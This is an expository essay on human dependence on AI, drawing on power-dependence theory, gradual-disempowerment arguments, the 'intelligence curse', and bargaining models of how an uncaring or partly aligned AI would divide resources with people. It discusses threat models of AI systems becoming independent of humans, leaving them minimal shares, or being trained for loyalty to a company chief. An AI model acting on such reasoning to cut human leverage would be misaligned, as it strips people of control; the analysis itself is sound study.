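# Human dependence on AI and the incentive to understand it

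## What dependence, leverage and understanding mean

Human dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) means needing what AI systems supply and having no good alternative source. A person who cannot plan a week without a chatbot may be dependent in this way, as may a company, a government or, in the long run, humanity as a whole. People who work on AI policy and safety worry most about one-sided dependence, in which people need the systems, or the companies that own them, much more than those systems and companies need people. Some expect it to end in gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover, and humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture.

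The main questions are whether one-sided dependence on AI is likely and how it would affect people's motive to understand and control the systems. Dependence could strengthen that motive, because someone who cannot do without a machine has a lot to lose from its faults. But that person may also be unable to do anything about the faults, and would then have little reason to study them.

Hospital triage, the slow and skilled work of sorting patients by urgency, shows how this might come about. In December 2026 the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina was extending an AI voice agent, which talks with callers, to the nurse triage line at all eight of its locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). AI can also improve accuracy. *Emergency department triaging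 decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which nurses with an AI tool were better at spotting patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

Neither result shows dependence, because a hospital that still has its triage nurses can hand the work back to them. But a hospital encouraged by such results might stop replacing nurses who leave and take on more patients. If, after some years, nobody on the staff had ever done triage unaided, the hospital could no longer run triage without the system, even though nobody had decided to make it dependent.

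### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

The most useful definition of dependence comes from sociology. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. Someone who dominates one neighbour may be subservient to another, so power is a property of the relation between two parties.

Emerson therefore began from dependence. Actor A depends on actor B more, the more A has invested in goals that B can help or hinder, and less, the more easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts, so a substitute at ten times the price is a poor one. Emerson left the exact formula to experiment and committed himself only to the two directions. Power he defined as the amount of resistance by one party that the other could overcome, and he set it equal to the other party's dependence:

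P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Under this definition, two parties that depend on each other each have power over the other. If a hospital and its software supplier would each collapse without the other, each can win large concessions, though neither has the advantage. The relationship is one-sided to the extent that one party depends more than the other, a difference Emerson called the power advantage. Power in this sense is a potential, and it becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. It can also extend beyond the business that gave rise to it. A supplier that a hospital needs for triage could use that need to get better terms on patient data.

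Leverage, a slightly wider idea, is the ability to change another party's behavior by withholding something it needs or imposing a cost on it. Withholding works through dependence, as in Emerson's equations. Fines and lawsuits can work even on a party that needs nothing from whoever brings them.

Emerson also described four ways an unbalanced relation can become balanced. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find other sources of it. It can also give the stronger party something to value, such as status, or join with others in the same position so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party's values shift until giving in no longer hurts, but the imbalance remains.

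### From one user to all of humanity

When a person uses an app, the other party in the relationship is the company that runs it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory to assistants that remember their users. Over time, people rely on the assistant to keep track of their commitments and preferences, and if they cannot transfer that record to a competitor, they lose it when they leave. The company loses one customer. It depends considerably on its users as a group, but a single user gets no leverage from that without the others.

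A firm that relies on a supplier's AI model is much like the home builders in Emerson's example, who need capital from a lender. The builders are vulnerable if only one lender exists, but having several to choose from leaves each lender with little power over them. Similarly, a hospital that could replace one company's triage model with another's in a week depends very little on either company, although it may depend completely on having such a model. Competition between suppliers reduces dependence on each supplier but not on the technology.

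The United States military has already met a version of this problem. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracting, after the company insisted on keeping its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those models, named Claude, had been the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the press reports they link to on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March. The Pentagon came to rely more on Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and by April generals were calling small defence start-ups, as Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small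 AI rivals*. The Pentagon's dependence on one company therefore probably fell during the year, but its dependence on AI companies in general probably did not.

Emerson's account is harder to apply to humanity and AI systems as a whole, because its actors are people and groups with goals. An AI system may have no goals in any ordinary sense, but it still needs electricity, chips, repairs and somebody willing to run it. The English writer Samuel Butler based an argument on this kind of need in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were for the time being "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". He expected them to rule eventually, but to treat people kindly, much as people treat the animals they depend on.

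The comparison with farm animals is less comforting than Butler made it. People have depended on cattle for thousands of years, but this has given cattle no leverage because they cannot withhold their milk to get better treatment. Emerson's equations are based on the assumption that the party being depended on can withhold what it provides. People can do this to machines, but large numbers of people can do it only by acting together.

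*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with Butler's sentence about kindness and gives it a conditional answer. Lo and Zhao model natural selection among AI lineages, families of systems that share the same trained parameters and so can all fail at once. Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, whether or not the systems want anything. Human help after a shared failure can favour lineages that serve people if people direct the help to those lineages accurately enough and the systems cannot recover well enough on their own. Lo and Zhao expect neither condition to last by itself.

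### Frequent use, attachment and control

How often people use something doesn't show how much they depend on it. Someone who uses a search engine fifty times a day could switch to another tomorrow, while a hospital may depend entirely on an emergency generator that it starts twice a year.

In practice the two often go together. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four called themselves dependent, and they typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Yet their median rating of the statement that losing access would be unbearable was the lowest on the scale. They mostly described handing over work and feeling their own skills fade. One programmer, who now reviewed more code than they wrote, noticed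 a decline in their coding ability. These are impressions, not measurements of skill, but they fit Emerson's definition well, because for many tasks the main alternative to AI is doing the work oneself, which becomes harder as skills fade.

Dependence need not involve emotional attachment. Only five of the self-described dependent users in that study reported using chatbots for companionship. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested a questionnaire that scores reliance for tasks and decisions separately from reliance for company. Answers from 386 Spanish-speaking participants supported treating the two as related but distinct. Dependence and attachment can also occur together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes people who came back over 40 to 300 or more exchanges,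 asked whether to shower or eat first, and had dismissed, avoided or never mentioned other sources of support. But a hospital can depend entirely on a system that nobody there feels any affection for.

Depending on something also doesn't mean being under its control. Butler conflated the two at the end of his letter, when he called for the destruction of every machine and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The impossibility would show that the withdrawal cost, the loss from ceasing to use a system, had become too high to bear, but not that the machines were directing anybody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control comes in degrees and at different levels, and people can lose it without any AI system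 gaining it. A hospital's managers may keep control of the budget and the opening hours while losing it over the order in which patients see a doctor. If the triage system breaks down, they lose more control without anyone else gaining it.

### The right to switch a system off

A hospital that owns its triage system has formal authority over it, meaning the right to decide whether to turn it off. How useful that right is depends on how much effective control the hospital has over what happens.

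The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of this difference (their term for effective control is "real authority"). A principal, the boss, and an agent, the subordinate, have to choose a project. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their interests agree. By making an effort she finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply, and the agent finds out with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

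EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal never gives up the right to overrule it. If she is informed a tenth of the time (E = 0.1) and the agent nine-tenths (e = 0.9), the agent decides in 81 per cent of cases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the circumstances that increase the agent's influence, and both are common at a triage desk.

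The model describes people in organisations, and applying it to the hospital would overstate the hospital's control in one respect. It assumes that the principal can always overrule the agent once she knows enough, but effective control also requires an acceptable alternative. A hospital might know that its system ranks some patients badly and still keep it running, because an evening without triage would be worse.

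The Pentagon's case shows the gap between having the right to drop an AI supplier and actually completing the move. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in late September 2026, so its formal authority stood (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But two weeks earlier, about seven months after the designation, the Pentagon was still moving its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It was still doing so even though officials described the schedule as fast and other suppliers were willing to step in.

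### Predicting, explaining and checking

"Understanding" an AI system can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain why it does it, or tell whether its output is right. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A nurse who has worked with a triage system for a year may reliably predict that it will rank an old man with chest pain first, without knowing why. An engineer may be able to explain the ranking using interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, without knowing whether the ranking is medically sound. A doctor who examines the man can check the ranking without being able to predict or explain it.

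Checking a particular output or action in this way is verification, and its difficulty depends partly on what information the system provides. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which it can treat only as a suggestion. An urgency score on its own is soft information, but including the blood pressure reading behind it makes it at least partly hard, since a nurse can take the reading again.

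The motive to understand is separate from the ability to understand. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal stops learning when learning a little more would take more effort than it is worth to her. She may stop early because she lacks ability and finds learning difficult, or because she lacks motive and has little to gain. In both cases an observer would see her approving proposals without reading them, but training and better tools help only with the lack of ability. If she could not overrule the agent whatever she found out, she would gain nothing from learning about his proposals, however large B was.

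E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes a society that has lost both. Humanity lives in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies its food, air and conversation. The Machine is still in theory a human tool, but people serve it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Those who understood the whole Machine have died, and each of their successors has mastered only part of the instructions they left. When the music develops a fault and the bath water begins to stink, people complain to a committee, which promises to forward the complaint. After a while they stop minding, an adjustment that Emerson named "cost reduction" half a century later. Even when the committee admits that the apparatus for mending the Machine needs mending, a famous lecturer recommends patience and his audience applauds.

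The order of events in Forster's story is plausible, although fiction is not evidence of how real people behave. Specialisation first took away people's ability to understand the Machine. Their wish to have it repaired faded later, after complaining had stopped producing repairs.

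## How replacing human work could end human leverage

The people in Forster's story can complain, but they have nothing to withhold. Most people today can quit, strike, shop elsewhere, refuse to fight or vote a government out. Those who worry about gradual disempowerment think these options could lose their effect if AI did the work that employers and governments now need people for.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out this worry in a 2025 paper, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing a career, condenses into six claims. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from economics or military strategy. Taken together, their arguments rest on four premises:

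1. Companies, states and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, buyers and audiences.
2. AI can come to fill these roles better and more cheaply.
3. Competition punishes those who keep people in the roles anyway.
4. Votes, ownership and laws lose their force once nobody powerful needs the people they protect.

If all four are true, dependence on AI will become one-sided, and people will have little to bargain with.

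### Losses in the economy, the state and culture

In the economy, AI starts to replace people when it outperforms them. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its rivals copy it. Later the systems plan business strategy too, and when a board acts against their advice, the share price plummets. The directors still have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, but they can no longer overrule the systems without hurting the firm.

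Something similar happens in government, where politicians use AI advisers to win elections, agencies hand services over to AI systems, and officials eventually find that they don't understand those systems well enough to change what the systems do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), summarising Kulveit and colleagues, describes the end point as a bureaucracy that is effective but gives citizens no way to take part in governing.

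In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Media companies use them to make content more addictive, which changes what people want and, in time, how they vote. It is less clear that people stop being needed here, since media companies need an audience. But advertisers pay to reach that audience because it has money to spend, so this protection depends on whether the economy still leaves people with money.

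A loss of leverage in one area can speed up losses in the others. If AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, its government has more reason to listen to them than to wage earners, and may relax the rules that slow the replacement of workers. Workers who lose income matter less to advertisers and political donors. If AI-made media also leave voters distracted or divided, the government will meet less opposition when it relaxes more rules.

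Jedlička objects that all the feedback in such scenarios pushes in the same direction, although people notice what is happening to them and organise, strike and vote. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People may even act before anything has happened, much as customers who believe that a bank will fail can cause a run on it. Jedlička therefore expects people's anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the AI itself does.

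The possibility that people will resist AI is a serious objection to any forecast that human leverage will decline smoothly. But people have mostly resisted new technology when someone still needed their work. A dockers' strike succeeds because ships can't unload without dockers. Resistance to AI would have to come while refusing to work could still hurt someone, and if people lose leverage gradually, there is no obvious time to start.

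### The resource curse and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why large organisations look after ordinary people. People provide a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether those in power stay there. A state that relies on taxes collects more when its citizens are productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. Similarly, Silicon Valley companies provide perks such as laundry service because productive programmers bring in more profit.

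In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek points out that for most of history the scarce input was land, and humans were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made labour scarce instead. Korinek thinks AI may reverse this if it lets machines reproduce labour.

Some states already get by without taxing their people much. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Part of the explanation is that a ruler who lives on oil must pay to extract it and get it to the ports, but earns nothing extra from better schools and has little reason to support small businesses or provide a safety net. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI revenue to face the same incentives, and they call this the intelligence curse. They expect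 it to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them.

Oil states have a mixed record. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to earn a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early life fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler needed taxpayers, so that can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

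Norway did better still. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and its people are among the longest-lived, richest and best-educated in the world. The usual explanation is that when Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, and a press that watched both. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

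Norway is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't show how a democracy behaves once it can do without productive citizens. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil brings in about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway's government raises most of its money from other sources, so it still needs its citizens to be productive.

Better evidence comes from people who already produce nothing for the market. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, few of whom will repay the money in taxes. Governments do this partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old, but also because many citizens think it right. So economic need is only one source of protection. Still, the people who now pay for pensions are mostly workers with some power of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027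 scenario, warned in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". No country has yet had a population in which nearly everyone produces nothing for the market, so we don't know how generous one would be.

Drago and Laine argue that companies need customers with money, but these customers don't have to be ordinary people. A mining company could sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a data centre, which sells computing back to the mine. The owners would decide what all this activity was for, whether that meant colonising Mars or their own pleasure.

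### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) explains why wages wouldn't fall to zero even if AI could do everything that people do. Restrepo assumes that people work out how to do every kind of economically useful work with computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Because compute is still limited at any given time, someone who does a job herself frees the compute that would otherwise do it. In a competitive market, her wage settles at the value of that compute.

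Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work, or that work becomes extremely valuable. It can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves, but employers would automate any job that paid more than the compute needed to replace the worker would cost.

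In the simplest case all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills. Output then becomes

Y = A(Q + CH),

where Q is the amount of compute in the economy, H is the number of workers, C is the compute needed to replace one of them, and A is the value of what one unit of compute produces. Each worker earns A × C.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, replacing each would take 10 units of compute, and a unit of compute produces $1 an hour. Each worker earns $10 an hour. With 1,000 units of compute, the economy produces $2,000 an hour and the workers receive half. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $100,000 an hour, but the workers still receive $1,000 between them, or 1 per cent. A general strike would cut output by half in the smaller economy but by only 1 per cent in the larger one, even though nobody's pay has fallen.

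Workers could therefore keep a wage and still lose their leverage. Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped, but once AI can replace human work, in Restrepo's words, "we would not be missed".

Workers as a group might even earn more than before. Restrepo imagines a few of them moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to. In an efficient market, such a move can't raise total output, so the workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it. This reasoning works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land or energy, they have to outbid the AI companies for it. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land and similar resources would still rise, but a tenant, who gets no income from land, could still end up worse off.

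A rise in total wages doesn't protect every worker. If compute is the main limit on automation, workers move gradually from one task to the next, but if the limit is knowing how to automate the work, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a whole occupation's pay, because employers stop paying extra for a skill that is no longer rare.

The economist Noah Smith is more optimistic. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of compute could produce $500 of drug research or $100 of bookkeeping, while an hour of a person's time produces $30 of bookkeeping. Using the compute for bookkeeping would give up $400 of value, so it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to the person.

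Restrepo agrees that human work has value because compute has other uses, but he denies that any essential work will stay exclusively human. If some did, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, until the shortage held back the whole economy and made that work worth automating. Smith's argument also works best when compute is the scarce resource, because people can live without it. If people and AI companies compete for farmland or electricity, people may be able to sell their work and still be unable to afford food.

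Another common reply is that people will always want some things from other people. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it sounds, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better medical AI because it lacked the human touch. The preference seems more likely to last in live music or sport, where the human performer is part of what the audience pays for. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well prefer human teachers, but that this doesn't give the government a reason to fund schools. People could pay one another for lessons and concerts, but they would still need food and electricity, and the companies selling these might not want anything people could offer in return.

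New kinds of work might also appear, as they have after earlier inventions. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* reports several such predictions from the technology industry. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human work will resist automation. James Manyika of Google explained why automating a task is much easier than automating a job. Boris Cherny, creator of the programming tool Claude Code, predicted that a new profession of "builders" would more than replace the lost software jobs. Executives who sell AI have an interest in calming people, and Platformer itself said these guests might be playing down the disruption.

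They could still be right about the next several years. A job usually contains some tasks that AI does badly, and as the other tasks get cheaper, demand for the whole job can rise. But an AI able to do every existing kind of work could probably do most new kinds too. Even people who expect AI to replace a lot of human work disagree about whether it will get that far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) finds that some of them expect only partial automation, while others envision near-complete replacement.

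### Competition and the speed of adoption

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects the world to enter what she calls the obsolescence regime, in which nobody can compete in business or in war without relying on AI. An employer that kept its human staff out of loyalty, or a government that insisted on human officials, would then fall behind. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this reliance to that of the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to fix them in time. Auditors may soon need AI to spot AI-assisted fraud, and Cotra expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces.

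This kind of competition can increase the use of AI even if nobody wants more of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a process that starts with AI systems writing emails and handling administrative tasks. Once rivals have to match the speed of AI-managed operations, they need more AI to keep up. People who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, and market pressure leaves them little room to negotiate.

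The pressure to replace humans with AI is greatest in war, where the penalty for falling behind may be defeat. Commanders will see systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that failing to adopt them may come to look irresponsible. It proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Such an agreement would remove the penalty for keeping humans in control, but only if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

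Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture exaggerates how fast institutions change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rebuild their plants and reorganise work around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

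Predictions of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000 per cent a year or more, the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin said in a February 2026 interview with Cotra. Those who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown at about 2 per cent a year for over a century, through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect faster change point out that growth was perhaps 0.1 per cent in 3000 BC. They argue that it sped up because more people had more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. AI systems and robots that could build more AI systems and robots might restart that loop without more people. Cotra leans towards this view, and thinks that in the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at any work they can do from a computer.

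People don't always mean the same thing by "powerful AI." Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel where seven or eight of the ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much milder idea of what such AI would be.

Slow adoption would give voters and unions time to act, which could matter a great deal because resistance depends so much on timing. But anyone who kept people in jobs that a rival had automated would still be at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is smallest where competition is weak or the law is strict. For example, a government can require a doctor to sign every prescription, so that no hospital in the country can get ahead by doing without doctors. Such laws work less well in trade and war, because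 rivals in other countries don't have to follow them.

### Whether votes, property and personal AI would protect people

Election results and laws take effect because many people carry them out. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises the question of whether military AI systems could permit the kind of human disobedience that may have prevented nuclear war. If they could not, whoever controlled them would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

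Economic pressure would weaken too. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that if companies could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them. They warned that such an economy could use up resources or produce waste on a scale that people couldn't survive. People would then have to rely on the companies for environmental protection as well as income, and the companies would need some reason other than profit to provide them.

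The threat of revolt, which greatly helped the people of Oman, might also disappear. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect nearly every serious threat to a government, and cheap autonomous drones to make an uprising hopeless. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

But votes still count when voters don't have jobs, as pensioners show. An elected government that obeys the courts and wants to be re-elected has a reason to serve unemployed voters, perhaps a stronger one if there are many of them. They would, however, have no way to compel a government that had decided to ignore them. So the fourth premise holds best where rulers are already inclined to break the rules, and it is weakest in a healthy democracy.

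Property might protect people better than wages, since most income in Restrepo's model goes to the owners of compute. He suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns or using them to pay everyone an income. Norway's oil fund is a working example of shared ownership. Without such a policy, the gains would go to those who already own a lot. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* notes that talent is hard to buy with money today, which gives talented people without money a chance to rise. Anyone who could buy equivalent work from an AI system would need them less.

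A share in a data centre has value only if courts and police enforce the owner's claim to it, so people who live on dividends still depend on a government that may not need them. Unlike workers, they can't halt production by going on strike.

Some researchers propose that ordinary people have powerful AI systems of their own. Drago and Laine want AI aligned directly to individual users, so that everyone has some control in the AI economy, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent human interests while remaining competitive. A good delegate could read a contract or find a better supplier. It could also help thousands of people with the same grievance find one another, which is one of Emerson's ways of correcting an imbalance of power.

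But a delegate can't withhold what its owner doesn't have, and a rich opponent can run more or better delegates. A delegate might also serve someone other than its owner. Cotra fears that an AI company might train its models to be loyal to its chief executive, or keep the best ones for itself. She proposes requiring such companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that they do.

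### How far replacement has gone

By 2026 several companies had announced large layoffs and linked them to plans to automate jobs with AI. *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I. Human Work Force* reported that it was still unclear whether AI had reduced the total labour force. But the graduates who had booed commencement speakers for talking about AI had reason to worry. Entry-level workers seemed most likely to be affected, and human programmers looked like an "endangered species", though their profession had recently promised six-figure salaries.

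Employment is a poor measure of leverage, because everyone in Restrepo's model can keep a job while labour's share of national income falls towards zero. That share is a better measure, but it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising rents or weaker unions. Evidence that AI was the cause would have to include rising income for the owners of compute and falling pay in the occupations where AI does most of the work.

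Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that share approached the 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil, or the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia does, and AI companies were paying most of it, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. A country could reach that point while most of its people still had jobs, with its finance ministry more worried about how a few AI companies were doing than about how its people were doing.

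## What each side can demand when only one needs the other

Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence, but his equations don't show how much power a party needs to do well. This matters because people could lose a lot of leverage over AI and still gain from it overall. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) offers a way to work out how much leverage they can lose and still benefit.

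Mohseni challenges the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for both. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, and they judge the benefit by how each partner would do without the other. By that standard, the relationship is a mutualism only if people are better off with AI than they were before it existed. In the model, people are better off only while they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them.

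### How a voluntary deal can leave one side worse off

Suppose a farmer makes $40 a day on rented land. A newcomer also makes $40 a day, and together they could make $100. If they can't agree on how to split it, each still makes $40 alone. Economists call this fallback the disagreement point. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. When they are only splitting money, they share the gain equally. The farmer and the newcomer gain $20 in total by working together, so each takes home $50.

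Now suppose the newcomer could outbid the farmer for the land, leaving the farmer with only $10 a day if they failed to agree. A deal now produces $50 more than the two would make in total without one. Splitting that gain equally gives the newcomer $65 and the farmer $35. Nobody has used force, and the farmer is right to accept, since $35 is better than $10, but the farmer was making $40 before the newcomer arrived.

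Humanity could end up in the farmer's position. Talks with AI systems or their owners wouldn't have to end in war for people to lose something. It would be enough for the other side to outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni writes the human disagreement point as

d_H = (1 − δ)b_H,

where b_H is how well off people were before AI and δ is the fraction of this that they would lose if bargaining failed. Unless δ is zero, people might reasonably accept a deal that leaves them worse off than before.

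### How much an uncaring AI would give up

The model has one unit of resources to divide between two parties, humans and AI. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI counts as a party because it behaves as if it pursued a goal, whether or not it has any inner experience. Human welfare is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s is 1 and humans have everything, so b_H is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI then raises s, perhaps through better crops and medicines, and people can live as well as before on a smaller share. That share, x_h, is the one at which sx equals 1, so

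x_h = 1/s.

If AI doubles the productivity of resources, people need half as much to be as well off as before, and a tenth as much if productivity rises tenfold.

Three more numbers describe the AI. Its capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Its alignment, α, is the weight it puts on human welfare as opposed to its own goal, from 0 to 1.

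Suppose α is 0, so that the AI gives people resources only as payment for their help. Without people, it could use all the resources at reduced productivity and achieve κθ. With their help it works at full productivity, but on a smaller share, and achieves κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

An AI that would keep 70 per cent of its productivity without people would therefore never give them more than 30 per cent of the resources. Since people need more than x_h to gain from the relationship, both sides can gain only if

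θ < 1 − x_h.

Exchange stops protecting people once θ reaches 0.5 if s = 2, but it can protect them until θ reaches 0.9 if s = 10. These limits assume that people need a share no larger than x_h to keep working. If sustaining human labour and institutions takes a larger share, that share sets the limit.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If an AI becomes ten times as capable but needs people just as much, the value to it of human help and the value of what it could do alone both rise tenfold. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people, as well as how capable the systems are. The argument that people will lose out as AI improves holds only if more capable AI is also more independent. That is plausible if robots take over building chips and power stations, but it doesn't follow from the model.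 New kinds of work that only people could do might keep θ down indefinitely.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. What people get depends on bargaining power, which Mohseni adds to Nash's formula as a weight on each side's gain. An AI might have more bargaining power because it can wait longer or act faster. If it had nearly all the power, it would give people just enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement point, whichever was more. Suppose s is 3, people need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working, and they would lose half their earlier welfare if bargaining broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then leave them with about half of what they had before AI, even if it couldn't function without them.

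Mohseni also imagines a future in which the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the damage people would suffer from a breakdown all grow together. With s = 3, exchange stops protecting people when θ reaches about 0.34, although in principle it could protect them until about 0.67. Competition between AI systems for human help would improve the terms for people, but only up to a share of 1 − θ, because beyond that an AI would give up more than the help is worth to it.

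### The alignment needed once people are no longer useful

When θ reaches 1, people have nothing left to sell, and an AI with α = 0 loses something on every unit of resources it leaves them. An AI with some concern for people might still leave them enough. Giving them x_h costs it κx_h of its own goal and gives them welfare of b_H. It will think this worthwhile only if αb_H is at least (1 − α)κx_h, which means

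α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

The more an AI could do with the resources, the more it has to care about people to leave them any. With x_h = 0.1 and b_H = 0.632, the AI needs an α of at least 0.14 when κ = 1, about 0.94 (10/10.632) when κ = 100, and 0.999 when κ = 10,000.

These figures depend on the units used for human welfare and for the AI's goal, so an engineer couldn't test an AI for a score of 0.94. The upward trend holds in any units, but only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's.

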